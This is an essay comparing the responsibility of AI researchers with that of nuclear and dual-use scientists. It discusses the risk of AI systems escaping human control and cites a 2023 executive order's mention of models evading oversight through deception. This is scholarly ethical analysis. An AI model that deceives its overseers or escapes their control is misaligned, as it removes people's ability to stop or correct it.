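# Do AI Researchers Bear a Special Responsibility for Systems That Might Escape Human Control? A Comparison with Nuclear Weapons and Other Dual-Use Science

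## The argument that AI differs from the bomb

An atomic bomb can kill only if somebody decides to use it or the safeguards around it fail. Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) fear that an advanced system could do harm on the same scale without anybody deciding on it, and that people might be unable to stop it. The physicists who built the bomb left other people with the terrible choice of whether to use it. If this fear about AI is right, AI researchers are in a different position, because they might be the last people with a choice to make.

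Most comparisons of AI researchers and nuclear scientists focus on their similarities. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, starts with the 1939 letter in which the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to begin a nuclear weapons programme before Germany could build a bomb. The American programme that followed, the Manhattan Project, produced the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. According to Posner, its scientists understood the danger better than anyone but felt powerless to limit it, and he hears the same alarm from AI engineers today. *AI's Oppenheimer moment?*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, discusses the film director Christopher Nolan's remark that leading AI researchers see the present as their "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first bombs. The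 group infers that these researchers accept some responsibility for how other people use what they make. But this is responsibility for misuse, meaning harm that a person chooses to do with a technology someone else made, and nuclear scientists bore at least as much of it. An argument that AI researchers have a further responsibility therefore has to start from a difference between the two cases.

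### From Wiener to Harari

In 1951, Alan Turing, a British founder of computer science, warned that a thinking machine might outthink its makers, and he mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments" as one way to keep such a machine subordinate (quoted in Wilks, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, 2019). Nine years later, an article by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained why an off switch may not be enough.

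Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by disputing the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put into it, so that people can always step in and change its course. His main reason for doubting this was speed. A machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, so criticism may come too late to matter, just as a driver who sees the danger may brake only after hitting the wall.

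The other reason was that an operator may not know when to press the off switch. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up, even though his muscles work, because he can no longer sense the position of his body. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. This happens even though nothing in the factory broke and nobody wished him harm. Wiener concluded that if people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

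Wiener's evidence came from checkers programs of the late 1950s, which could use their past games to adjust the weight given to each feature of the board, and after 10 to 20 hours could beat the person who had programmed them. He wrote that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". This is much weaker than escape from human control in the sense used here, in which an AI system acts against what people want and they can no longer stop it or reverse what it does. Anyone could have unplugged the checkers program. It showed that designers can lose the ability to predict a machine long before they lose the ability to stop it. To argue that the first loss could lead to the second, Wiener needed a case with great speed and high stakes, and he used nuclear war. A learning machine in charge of the button would have to train on war games, because learning from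 enough real nuclear wars would probably leave no survivors. If the rules of the game were slightly wrong, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener therefore feared the combination of the bomb and the learning machine, rather than contrasting the two.

Today's AI models take the learning in that checkers program much further. A model is a neural network, a mathematical function with as many as billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write the software that trains and runs it, but nobody writes the rules that turn a question into an answer. Engineers choose the data, the structure of the network and a measure of error, *L*. An automatic procedure then repeatedly changes each weight *w* to *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, a small step (of size *η*) in whichever direction reduces the error. Afterwards the engineers can read every weight and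 still often be unable to tell why the model answers as it does. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model receives a goal and produces an instruction, software carries the instruction out, and the result goes back into the model, often with no person approving each step. An agent's mistake can therefore take effect directly, whereas someone has to follow a chatbot's bad advice before it does anything.

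I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

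Writers who quote this passage tend to drop the proviso, as Gizmodo points out, along with the opening line about survival. The proviso makes human control depend on the machine's own help, whereas the safety of a nuclear weapon depends on locks, guards and good design. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper note in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, a teaching case for ethics students, that a superintelligent machine could by definition outsmart the people minding it. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the outcome would be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. The opening line of the 1965 paper, however, weakens the case for a duty to hold back, because if people will not survive without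 an ultraintelligent machine, refusing to build one is dangerous too.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, based the contrast on numbers rather than intelligence. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an April 2000 essay in *Wired* magazine, he observed that a bomb goes off only once, whereas a robot that can copy itself can become many and soon be beyond anyone's control. If a robot and all its copies each make one copy an hour, there will be more than a thousand robots after ten hours and more than a million after twenty. Joy's worry covered self-replicating products of genetics and nanotechnology as well as robotics, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil noted in a reply in Interactive Week (2000). It also applies fairly well to AI software, because a trained model is a file and copying a file costs almost nothing, although the largest models need expensive hardware to run, which limits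 where a copy could be useful.

Joy mixed this worry with another one. He argued that nuclear weapons took rare materials and the resources of a state, while the new technologies would come within the reach of small groups. That is a fear of misuse, since a terrorist who releases a self-copying machine has made a decision, as has a general who orders an air raid. Only copying that nobody wanted is relevant to the difference between AI and the bomb. Joy still looked back to the physicists, and a reply to him in *The Invisible Future* notes that he invoked Oppenheimer. It adds that doubters about nuclear technology such as Oppenheimer and Einstein were hardly Luddites.

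The historian Yuval Noah Harari told a London audience that AI is the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself, whereas "the decision to bomb Hiroshima was taken by a human" (Fortune, 2023). He also says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari* that an atom bomb cannot decide to start a war. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*, he said that people who invent an atom bomb decide which cities to bomb, but that an AI will start to make such decisions itself and eventually decide which new AIs to develop.

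This is the plainest version of the argument and, taken alone, the loosest. Thermostats and landmines also act without a further human decision. Harari's own examples are loans, job applications and autonomous weapons, where a bank, an employer or an army has delegated a decision and could in principle take it back. That is very different from a system nobody can stop, though Harari does think such delegation can lead to one. He told Fridman that he worries less about robots shooting people in the streets than about AI gradually gathering power until people no longer understand what is happening to them. But he added that he was not calling for a ban, and that deploying AI needs more care than developing it. On that view, a good part of the duty would fall on those who deploy AI systems.

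Not everyone accepts that AI differs from the bomb. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, concluded that the risk of AI is essentially like the risk of any powerful technology. He also concluded that the danger lies in indifference rather than malice, as Wiener's bottle factory had already suggested, so a machine need not be hostile to cause harm. These conclusions are compatible, because older technologies also cause harm without anyone deciding that they should. Boilers burst and dams give way, and nobody thinks this gives boilermakers a special moral responsibility. To set AI apart, the argument has to show that AI could cause this kind of harm on the scale of a nuclear weapon, and that people might be unable to stop it.

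### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Harm from a bomb requires a further human decision to use it.* This fails if a nuclear weapon could go off, or a nuclear war begin, without anybody having decided on it.
2. *An advanced AI system could do harm on that scale without such a decision, and people might be unable to stop it.* This fails if every route to such harm runs through a person who chooses it, or if people could always halt the system in time.
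3. *When no later human decision stands between the work and the harm, more of the responsibility rests on those who did the work.* This fails if another person's later choice never lightens the load on those who made the harm possible, or if responsibility simply goes missing when nobody chose the harm.
4. *AI researchers can foresee this and can do something about it.* This fails if the danger is too uncertain for them to foresee, or if nothing they do or refuse to do would change the outcome.

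*Conclusion: the duty of AI researchers to refrain or restrain is stricter than that of nuclear scientists, or different in kind.*

A duty to refrain rules out a piece of work altogether, while a duty to restrain requires researchers to limit, delay, contain or set conditions on their work, and to press others to do so. A stricter duty is one that would take more to justify going ahead. A duty that is different in kind is harder to define, but a case can be made that AI researchers have one. A physicist who worried about the bomb could warn or plead with the people who would decide on its use. If an AI system may escape human control, there might be no such people to appeal to, and the researcher would have to deal with the system itself, by building it so that people can stop it or by not building it.

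The argument would be damaged more if premise 4 were false than if premise 1 were. If premise 1 is false, AI researchers may still have a heavy duty, but nuclear scientists would have had a similar one, so only the comparison is weakened. Most philosophers think nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If they are right and premise 4 is false, there is no duty to compare.

Premise 3 depends on what counts as a "decision". Many human decisions would still come between an AI researcher's work and a disaster, such as an executive's decision to release the system or a customer's decision to switch the agent on. But unlike a president who orders a nuclear strike, these people do not intend the harm. The executive, for example, releases the system in the hope of selling it. Philosophers call a person whose free choice comes between someone's act and the harm an intervening agent, and the usual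 view is that such a person takes on some or all of the blame. It is much less clear that this is true of someone who is hasty or careless but does not wish to hurt anyone. If it is, AI differs less from the bomb, since many people will act hastily in both cases.

### Which responsibility, and special compared with whom

The word "responsibility" has two meanings, and the argument moves from one to the other. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable or blameworthy for harm that has happened, as a driver is after running a red light and hitting a cyclist. Forward-looking responsibility means having a duty now to prevent harm that might happen, as a lifeguard does even when nobody is in trouble. Premise 3 reads most naturally as a claim about blame, while the conclusion is about duty, so the argument needs a further step, roughly that people who would be to blame for a harm have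 a duty to guard against it beforehand. This step looks safe enough for most harms. In the extreme case that Good described, the argument has to rest entirely on the forward-looking duty, because nobody would be left to blame anybody.

Wiener also asked scientists to look ahead. He thought that fifty years in science are like one day in a person's life, so a single scientist sees only a small part of where the work is going. He argued that scientists must still use their imagination as far as it will go, and must not assume that the faster they put new powers to use, the better. He applied this rule to himself. In passages quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he describes deciding to give up secrecy and tell the public about the possibilities and dangers of the new machines.

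A special responsibility is a duty that only some people have, because of what they do, know or can prevent. AI researchers' responsibility could be special in three senses. They may owe more than ordinary citizens because they know more and are more closely involved in the work. They may have duties that come with a role they have taken on, as a doctor has a duty to care for her patients that a passer-by does not. Or they may owe more than other scientists, including nuclear scientists. The argument that AI differs from the bomb is meant to establish the third sense, but it is easy to argue for one of the first two by mistake. Oppenheimer knew far more about nuclear weapons than the public did, and his role carried heavy duties. Showing that AI researchers are in the same position would show only that their responsibility is as great as his was.

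In this argument, an AI researcher is anyone who does or directs technical work that goes into making the most capable AI systems. Most are scientists and engineers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. The term also includes academics whose published methods these companies use, AI safety specialists whose work goes into the same models, and the heads of the companies to the extent that they decide what to train. It does not include a hospital that buys a diagnostic program or a programmer who adds a chatbot to a shop's website.

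Members of the group differ in what they can prevent. Harari argued in his *Noema* interview that even a brilliant physicist cannot build a bomb without miners, engineers and farmers to feed them all, and that people who understand nuclear physics have usually taken orders from people who understand ideology. In AI, the person giving the orders is sometimes also a researcher. Premise 4 may therefore be easier to defend for the head of a frontier developer than it was for a Manhattan Project physicist, though it may be no easier for a junior engineer at the same company.

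## What scientists owe for the uses others make of their work

Judging whether AI researchers owe more than nuclear scientists did requires an account of what nuclear scientists owed. Philosophers have mostly approached that question through the ethics of dual-use research, whose results can be used both for good and for serious harm. Nuclear physics is the classic example, but most recent writing concerns biology, where the same experiment may help a laboratory make a vaccine and a terrorist make a weapon. In these cases any harm would come through someone else's later decision, so this literature is a guide to what scientists owe in the situation that premise 1 describes.

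### The dual-use problem

Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, gives a definition in three parts. Somebody faces the dual-use problem when

1. she has to choose whether to pursue a project or policy that is likely to create scientific knowledge or to spread it more widely;
2. people could use that knowledge in morally desirable and in morally undesirable ways; and
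3. the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether she may go ahead.

Conditions 1 and 2 fit almost all of science. Metallurgists' findings go into kitchen knives, which people sometimes use to stab each other, but nobody thinks metallurgists face a moral quandary. Condition 3 excludes them. It also means that the definition doesn't settle what anyone should do, because anyone who clearly ought to stop, or clearly may go on, does not have the problem. Journal editors, research funders and governments can have the problem too.

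Responsibility for how others use one's work was an acute problem for several people who worked on the Manhattan Project or thought about joining it. As Douglas describes their position, a bomb might deter war, but somebody might also use it in an unjustified attack.

One way to deal with the problem is what he calls a use assessment, in which the scientist works out how people are likely to use the knowledge and decides partly on that basis. She can also try to remove the problem, for example by finding a safeguard that prevents misuse without preventing good uses. Many scientists have done neither and have instead denied that the uses of their work were their concern.

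### The claim that scientists may ignore the uses

Oppenheimer said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. Although this literally describes how scientists behave, Douglas reads it as a claim about what they may do, because Oppenheimer offered it partly to answer moral criticism. When *Time* magazine ran a story about cruise missiles in its science section, the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin objected that missiles were technology and engineering, not science, and that the use and misuse of knowledge was a matter for "politicians, engineers and technologists". Douglas calls the view behind both remarks scientific isolationism, which holds that scientists may decide what to research without morally appraising its likely uses.

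Whether scientists are responsible for how others use their work is a separate question from whether governments should restrict that work. Someone can believe that the state has no right to censor a paper and still think that its author should not publish it. Similarly, opposing regulation doesn't commit an AI researcher to any particular view of her own duties.

Guillemin's line may also protect fewer people than he supposed. Ehni reports in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists* (2008) that the philosopher Hans Jonas thought science could claim freedom from all restriction only while it was pure contemplation. Jonas held that most sciences, apart from mathematics and cosmology, no longer were, because they depend on technology for their instruments and technological demand sets much of their direction. AI research is a clear case, because someone who trains a new model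 to learn about learning machines also builds a product.

Douglas objects to isolationism by comparing scientists with arms makers. Most people think a company that makes weapons should consider what its customers are likely to do with them, and they would expect the same of a company that makes weapon parts, or a household cleaner that criminals can turn into an illegal drug. Scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so scientists should consider its uses too, unless somebody can point to a relevant difference.

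An arms maker may not intend anyone to misuse his rifles and may not be directly responsible if they do. Douglas allows that these facts "may somewhat weaken" his obligation but denies that they remove it. If the later choice of a customer or a general only slightly reduces what a maker owes, then a maker whose product can do harm without any such choice, as an AI system might, owes only slightly more. Anyone who argues that AI researchers owe much more than nuclear physicists therefore has to hold that other people's choices greatly reduced what the physicists owed.

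Isolationists could reply that knowledge, unlike rifles, is valuable in itself. Perhaps it is, but its uses would be irrelevant only if that value outweighed every bad use, or nearly every one. Douglas points out that society would then have to spend vastly more on science, and pay for hospitals and schools only to the extent that they helped science. Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, likewise reject the idea that scientists should spend all their time producing valuable knowledge, since the benefits of science do not always outweigh the risk of misuse.

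The appeal to uncertainty is harder to dismiss. A scientist cannot know in advance exactly what a project will discover or what everyone who reads the results will do with them. An isolationist may conclude that assessing uses is futile or takes more effort than it is worth. Douglas answers the charge of futility with a hypothetical case in which there is a known way to get from a finding in nuclear physics or synthetic biology to a weapon, and evidence that a terrorist group wants one. Terrorists are more likely to use this finding than one with no such path and no such group, so the assessment has at least some predictive value. Assessment need not take scientists much effort, because a specialist agency could do most of it and rough rules of thumb are easy to apply. A government considering arming rebels in a civil war cannot know where the rifles will be in ten years either, yet few people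 would let it ignore the question.

Uncertainty also shrinks as a project goes on. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had altered the mousepox virus and produced a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. They had not expected this, but by the time they had to decide whether to publish, they knew what they had made and could ask whether somebody might try the same technique on smallpox.

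### Leaving the judgement to institutions

Isolationism looks more plausible if it excuses only individual researchers and their teams, and leaves governments, funders and other institutions to judge the uses of science. The need for somebody to judge them is then less of a problem, because these institutions will do it. Douglas doubts one argument for this narrower view, that a single scientist's refusal changes nothing, but he finds more promise in another, based on the division of moral labour. People can sometimes reach a moral goal more efficiently, on this argument, if they take on different responsibilities than if they all take on the same ones.

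Several professions already work this way. A lawyer argues for her client even if the other side deserves to win, and relies on the court to reach a fair verdict. A doctor does her best for her patient, while a health service decides which treatments it can afford. Even a shopkeeper who cuts his prices to drive out a new competitor may claim that he can ignore the harm, because the government regulates the market for the common good. The political philosopher John Rawls applied the same reasoning to a whole society, arguing that individuals are free to pursue their own ends if its main institutions take care of distributive justice. Scientists could similarly pursue the truth within limits that others set.

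This would save work, because scientists and regulators would not both assess the same project, and an agency could assess a whole class of experiments at once. It would also give each task to people who are good at it. A microbiologist can tell whether an experiment is well designed, but she does not read intelligence reports about terrorist groups. Ehni argues that only public authorities can supply that kind of information.

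Lev and Keren add that biases and limited knowledge make scientists prone to mistakes when they weigh the risks of their own studies against the benefits. They are arguing against what they call the maximalist claim, that scientists alone are responsible for dealing with misuse because they are well placed to judge how likely it is. They would rather divide the responsibility between scientists and others who are more likely to reach unbiased and comprehensive conclusions.

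Ignorance and bias need different remedies. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) reports that research in countries as different as the United Kingdom, Israel and Uganda has found that practising life scientists have little awareness of the dual-use threats in their own work. Teaching can probably correct that ignorance, but it is less likely to correct bias, because a scientist whose career depends on a project has a motive to find it safe, however much she knows. An outside assessor lacks that motive but can assess only what the scientists reveal, so the scientists still have a duty to be candid.

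Douglas accepts that dividing moral labour between scientists and regulators could be efficient, but denies that it frees scientists of responsibility. The arrangement works only if both sides do their part. If regulators do not assess the uses of research and scientists leave that job to them, nobody does it. In 2014 he thought that much of science lacked such assessment. The United States had a board to advise on publishing risky microbiology, but ethics committees mostly looked at how researchers carried out their work, and most funders asked about a project's benefits without asking who might misuse it.

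Matters were not much better in January 2026, if *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) is right that few or none of the parties involved, from researchers to governments, meet their responsibilities. The article admits that there is little research on the question, but it reports that only a few governments have policies on dual-use research, and that American policy tends to cover government-funded work and leave out work funded by companies. It also says that AI has no self-regulation at all, which is too strong, since leading AI companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments in 2023. But those were promises about the companies' own conduct, so a researcher who relies on them has not handed the judgement to an independent institution.

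Douglas and the 2026 article draw different conclusions when institutions fail to assess the uses of research. Douglas thinks scientists can then no longer leave that job to the institutions. The article compares the checks on research to slices of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes, and holds that if any one party fails, the research may be unethical. So a careful scientist without a regulator may carry on under Douglas's view but may have to stop under the article's. Douglas's position seems reasonable for a small experiment that one team fully understands. It looks weaker when the stakes are very high, because it then depends on scientists doing well at a task that Lev and Keren think they do badly.

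Douglas thinks scientists would still have to do something about misuse even if institutions were perfect. Suppose they had to make a quick check of their own only in the rare cases where the risk of misuse was clear and severe. The check would take little effort and might prevent a disaster, so it is hard to see how an arrangement without it could be more efficient. At most, then, the division of moral labour excuses scientists from thinking about misuse in ordinary cases. This excuse does not apply to the dual-use problem, which arises only when the risk is serious.

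A Manhattan Project physicist could say with some justice that his government had taken over the judgement, since it had commissioned the bomb and would decide whether to use it. A researcher at a private AI company can say the same only to the extent that someone outside the company judges what it builds. This is one reason to think that AI researchers owe more than the physicists did, but it depends on outside review, not on whether AI systems can act on their own. It would disappear if governments reviewed AI properly, and it would apply equally to a private company that made bombs.

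### Which duties, and when they apply

Thinking about the uses of one's work is only a start, and Ehni tries to work out what else a scientist may have to do. He imagines one who publishes research on altering cells and describes how the method could make a certain bacterium more dangerous. Some months later, somebody carries out an attack that is obviously based on the article. The scientist did not take part in the attack or encourage it, but he did create one of the conditions that it needed. Ehni compares him to a man who leaves a pile of stones lying about, or explains where to find stones that would go through a window. In most places that is harmless. If people nearby are looking for stones to throw, and he should have known it, he has been negligent. Ehni concludes that the scientist bears a low degree of responsibility, but he thinks that even this could support strict duties when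 the outcome is fatal. He suggests four:

- to refrain from certain kinds of research;
- to look systematically for dual-use applications, in order to warn of the dangers;
- to inform public authorities about those dangers;
- to keep dangerous results secret.

These duties can conflict. Stopping a line of research also stops the search for countermeasures, and a systematic search for harmful applications may produce knowledge that ought to stay secret. Ehni regards all four as imperfect duties in Immanuel Kant's sense, because what they require depends so much on the case. Perfect duties, such as not making false promises, allow no exceptions, while imperfect duties, such as helping others, are still binding but leave people to judge when and how to act on them. He thinks this judgement is too heavy a burden for a single scientist or editor, and wants a joint authority of scientists and public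 officials to take on as much of it as possible.

Kuhlau and colleagues (2008), in *Taking due care*, focus more on the limits of such duties. They test six proposed obligations of life scientists against five criteria for preventable harm. They conclude that life scientists are not responsible for preventing or responding to bioterrorism. It is more reasonable to expect scientists to consider the harmful implications of their research, protect access to sensitive materials and knowledge, and report activities of concern. Their duty to prevent harm is limited to harm that is "foreseeable and highly probable".

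Many dangerous projects would pass that test. If a project has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, the harm is far from highly probable, yet the expected number of deaths is 10,000. The same group has also proposed a precautionary principle with a lower threshold, which *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes. It requires the scientific community to take precautions where there is "serious and credible concern" that legitimate research threatens human health and security. The philosopher Steve Clarke has asked why anyone needs such a principle, when ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already count plausible and serious risks. Lev and Keren complain that precaution gives scientists little guidance. The complaint is understandable, since a precaution might mean locking the freezer or ending the whole project.

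Official statements can be weaker still. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, told scientists to refuse research that has "only harmful consequences for humankind", as *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* recounts. Academies in more than 60 countries endorsed the statement. But research with only harmful consequences is not dual-use, and hardly anybody would defend it. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* analyses eight codes of conduct and finds a more useful rule among them, that scientists should modify their research to reduce its risks, which is a mild version of a duty to restrain.

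### When nobody misuses anything

All this advice assumes there is somebody to guard against. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) makes the assumption explicit by holding that a thing can become dual-use if and only if it lends itself to both good and bad, and somebody other than its intended user means to misuse it. The philosopher Seumas Miller also counts harm from culpable negligence, though not from accidents that nobody could have foreseen. Even in cases of negligence, there is still a person who uses the thing carelessly.

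Language models, the kind of AI that produces text, entered this debate as potential tools for deception. When the American company OpenAI announced its model GPT-2 in 2019, many people feared that propagandists would use it to automate fake news. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave each of 500 people one of four articles about the seizure of a North Korean ship, three written by GPT-2 and one from the *New York Times*. Between 58 and 72 per cent of readers found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for the *Times* article. OpenAI released larger versions of the model in stages and watched for misuse, but two master's students rebuilt the largest version and put it online before the company did.

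The term "dual-use" fits such a model with little stretching. Ethicists who apply it argue that the size of a harm matters morally and the mechanism does not, so the term should cover more than a list of dangerous microbes. They also include careless uses, such as flooding the internet with plausible nonsense without meaning to deceive anyone. Some would go further and adapt for language models the seven categories of worrying research that an American biosecurity board drew up for the life sciences. Their proposal covers harmful behaviour that arises in training without any designer intending it. Its supporters would spread responsibility across everyone involved, from those who choose the training data to the final user. They would not hold researchers liable for everything a model later does, just as they would not hold parents liable for everything their children do.

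Hähnel extends the term differently. A language model may help people build other dangerous things, and nobody can list these in advance. He calls this a higher-order risk. It makes possible uses much harder to assess than in nuclear physics, where it was fairly clear what the weapon would be. But in his examples, such as a terrorist who learns how to make a bomb, a person with a bad purpose still causes the harm.

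President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dropped even that requirement. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general-purpose model that is very good at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to be so. Its examples were making it much easier for non-experts to acquire weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception. Weapons and cyberattacks fit the older idea of a person misusing a tool, but evading human control may not, because the model itself might do the deceiving. The order required companies to tell the government how they trained and tested the most powerful models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which gave American researchers less reason to leave the judgement to the government.

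Lumping these dangers together in one definition hardly matters for a reporting rule, since a government would want to know about all of them, but it matters more for working out what researchers owe. Douglas's definition concerns knowledge that people could use in undesirable ways. If an AI system escapes from human control, its owners may have been using it as they intended, just as Wiener's factory owner used his machines to make bottles. Replacing "misuse" with "harm" in the definition would make it cover such a system, but it would also cover bursting boilers and medicines with side effects, and calling any of these dual-use would have little point. Biologists have a separate word, biosafety, for protection against accidents with dangerous organisms, and escape from human control looks more like a biosafety failure.

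In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones would keep the term "dual use" but shift its emphasis from what researchers intended to who can notice a risk and act on it. That is a sensible question to ask about a harm nobody chose, but also about any risky enterprise, and he concedes that the concept does not determine what to prohibit or permit.

Most of the case against isolationism applies whether a person or a machine would do the damage. Knowledge is not worth every risk, and researchers can rely on an institution to check for risks only if it actually does so. *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (Brenneis, 2025) argues that because AI is difficult to govern, safeguards have to come early in the research process, where researchers have the most influence. The four duties apply less well when a machine would do the damage. Secrecy may keep a dangerous method away from a terrorist,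 but it does not restrain a system that the researchers are running themselves, and that system could do harm before there is anything to publish.

Ehni's reasoning about complicity is even harder to apply. Complicity means sharing in someone else's wrong. The scientist in his example bears some responsibility because he helped an attacker, but only a little because the attacker did the rest. Without an attacker, he has nothing to be complicit in. Hähnel touches on this difficulty in a note about an AI system that causes harm without anyone intending it. Such a case may open a responsibility gap, in which an autonomous system causes harm and, some philosophers claim, it would be unfair to blame anybody. Hähnel does not want to add a dual-use dilemma to that gap, and says that the responsibility of those who research and release such systems needs to be reconsidered. If there is no misuser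 to share the blame, they are responsible for the harm in their own right or nobody is.

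## Whether nuclear weapons stay under human control

Nuclear scientists could share their responsibility with someone else only if someone else stood between their work and the harm. According to Premise 1, someone always did, namely whoever decided to use the bomb. But people can control a nuclear weapon in one sense and not in another. Control can mean that physicists can predict and limit what an explosion does, that an army can ensure its weapons go off only when the right person gives the order, or that the scientists who made the weapons have a say in what happens to them.

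### Control of the explosion

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a new hydrogen device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Such a device uses a fission explosion, the kind that destroyed Hiroshima, to make light atomic nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives the prediction as 4 to 8 megatons, but even 8 megatons is only about half the actual yield.

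The usual explanation concerns the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium, which is a heavy form of hydrogen. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the share of lithium-6 at 40 per cent, and the rest was lithium-7. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction and expected little from the lithium-7. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 as well:

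⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This reaction absorbs a little energy but produces tritium (³H) and releases the neutron again. The device therefore had much more fusion fuel than the designers had allowed for. The extra fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel. *Probing the Improbable* treats the test as a case in which scientists understood the underlying theory but used too narrow a model. The full story of the miscalculation was still classified in 2014.

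Within hours, radioactive debris was falling on inhabited islands. In *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) estimate that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The Americans evacuated 236 islanders, but the people of Rongelap and Utirik atolls waited about two days. The debris also reached a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men on board, 14 miles outside the zone that the US Navy had closed to shipping. One of the men, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Brookings attributes his death to acute radiation poisoning, while the National Security Archive attributes it to liver ailments that the radiation may have made worse. The US government gave his widow about $2,800.

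Kunkle and Ristvet deny that a mistake about lithium poisoned these people. At the request of the scientists running the test, the designers had calculated that the yield could conceivably reach 15 megatons, and the scientists used the maximum yield to decide how far away their own aircraft should stay. A 7-megaton test the following month produced a cloud almost as large, so fallout would have reached the islands even if Bravo's yield had matched the prediction. The site mattered more than the mistake. The scientists set Bravo off on a reef because their instruments needed solid ground, and the explosion threw up pulverised coral that soon fell back to earth.

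The planners had also chosen not to evacuate the islanders. Before the first big hydrogen test, in 1952, they had moved the nearest islanders onto a ship, but they measured so little fallout that the precaution looked excessive. For the 1954 tests, with budgets shrinking, the policy was to make every effort to avoid evacuating anybody.

People therefore made all the decisions that led to the harm, but none of them decided to harm anyone. If "use" in premise 1 means using a bomb against an enemy, Castle Bravo refutes the premise, though not the weaker claim that somebody has to set the bomb off. The scientists who ran the test could share responsibility with the officials who approved it, but they could not point to an attacker who had used their work for his own purposes. In that respect they were more like the AI researcher in the argument than premise 1 suggests.

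### Control of the weapon and of the order to fire

Armed forces have to store nuclear weapons, fly them and keep them ready for years. They want a weapon to go off every time the proper authority orders it and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Each goal makes the other harder to achieve. An extra lock makes an accident or a theft less dangerous, but it can also jam on the day of an attack.

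The permissive action link is one such lock. It keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so a rogue officer or a thief cannot simply set it off. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that the Americans shared this technology with the Soviet Union, since each side was safer if the other's weapons had locks. Protection against accidents depends mostly on other parts, which keep stray electricity away from the detonators. In 1968 American officials set a target for these parts of no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental nuclear explosion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. For a stockpile of 30,000 weapons, roughly the American number at the time, the first figure gives a total chance of at most 30,000 × 10⁻⁹, or about 1 in 33,000. But such figures come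 from models, because nobody can test a weapon a billion times, and models can be badly wrong, as one was at Bikini.

Earlier weapons had been less safe. The experimental devices of 1954 lacked the safety features of production weapons, as Kunkle and Ristvet note, and the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory thought it very dubious to fly one out of an airfield near Honolulu. Even production weapons could come close to disaster. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One came down by parachute and went through much of its arming sequence. Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts, found in a 1969 memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. He thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have defeated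 that switch too.

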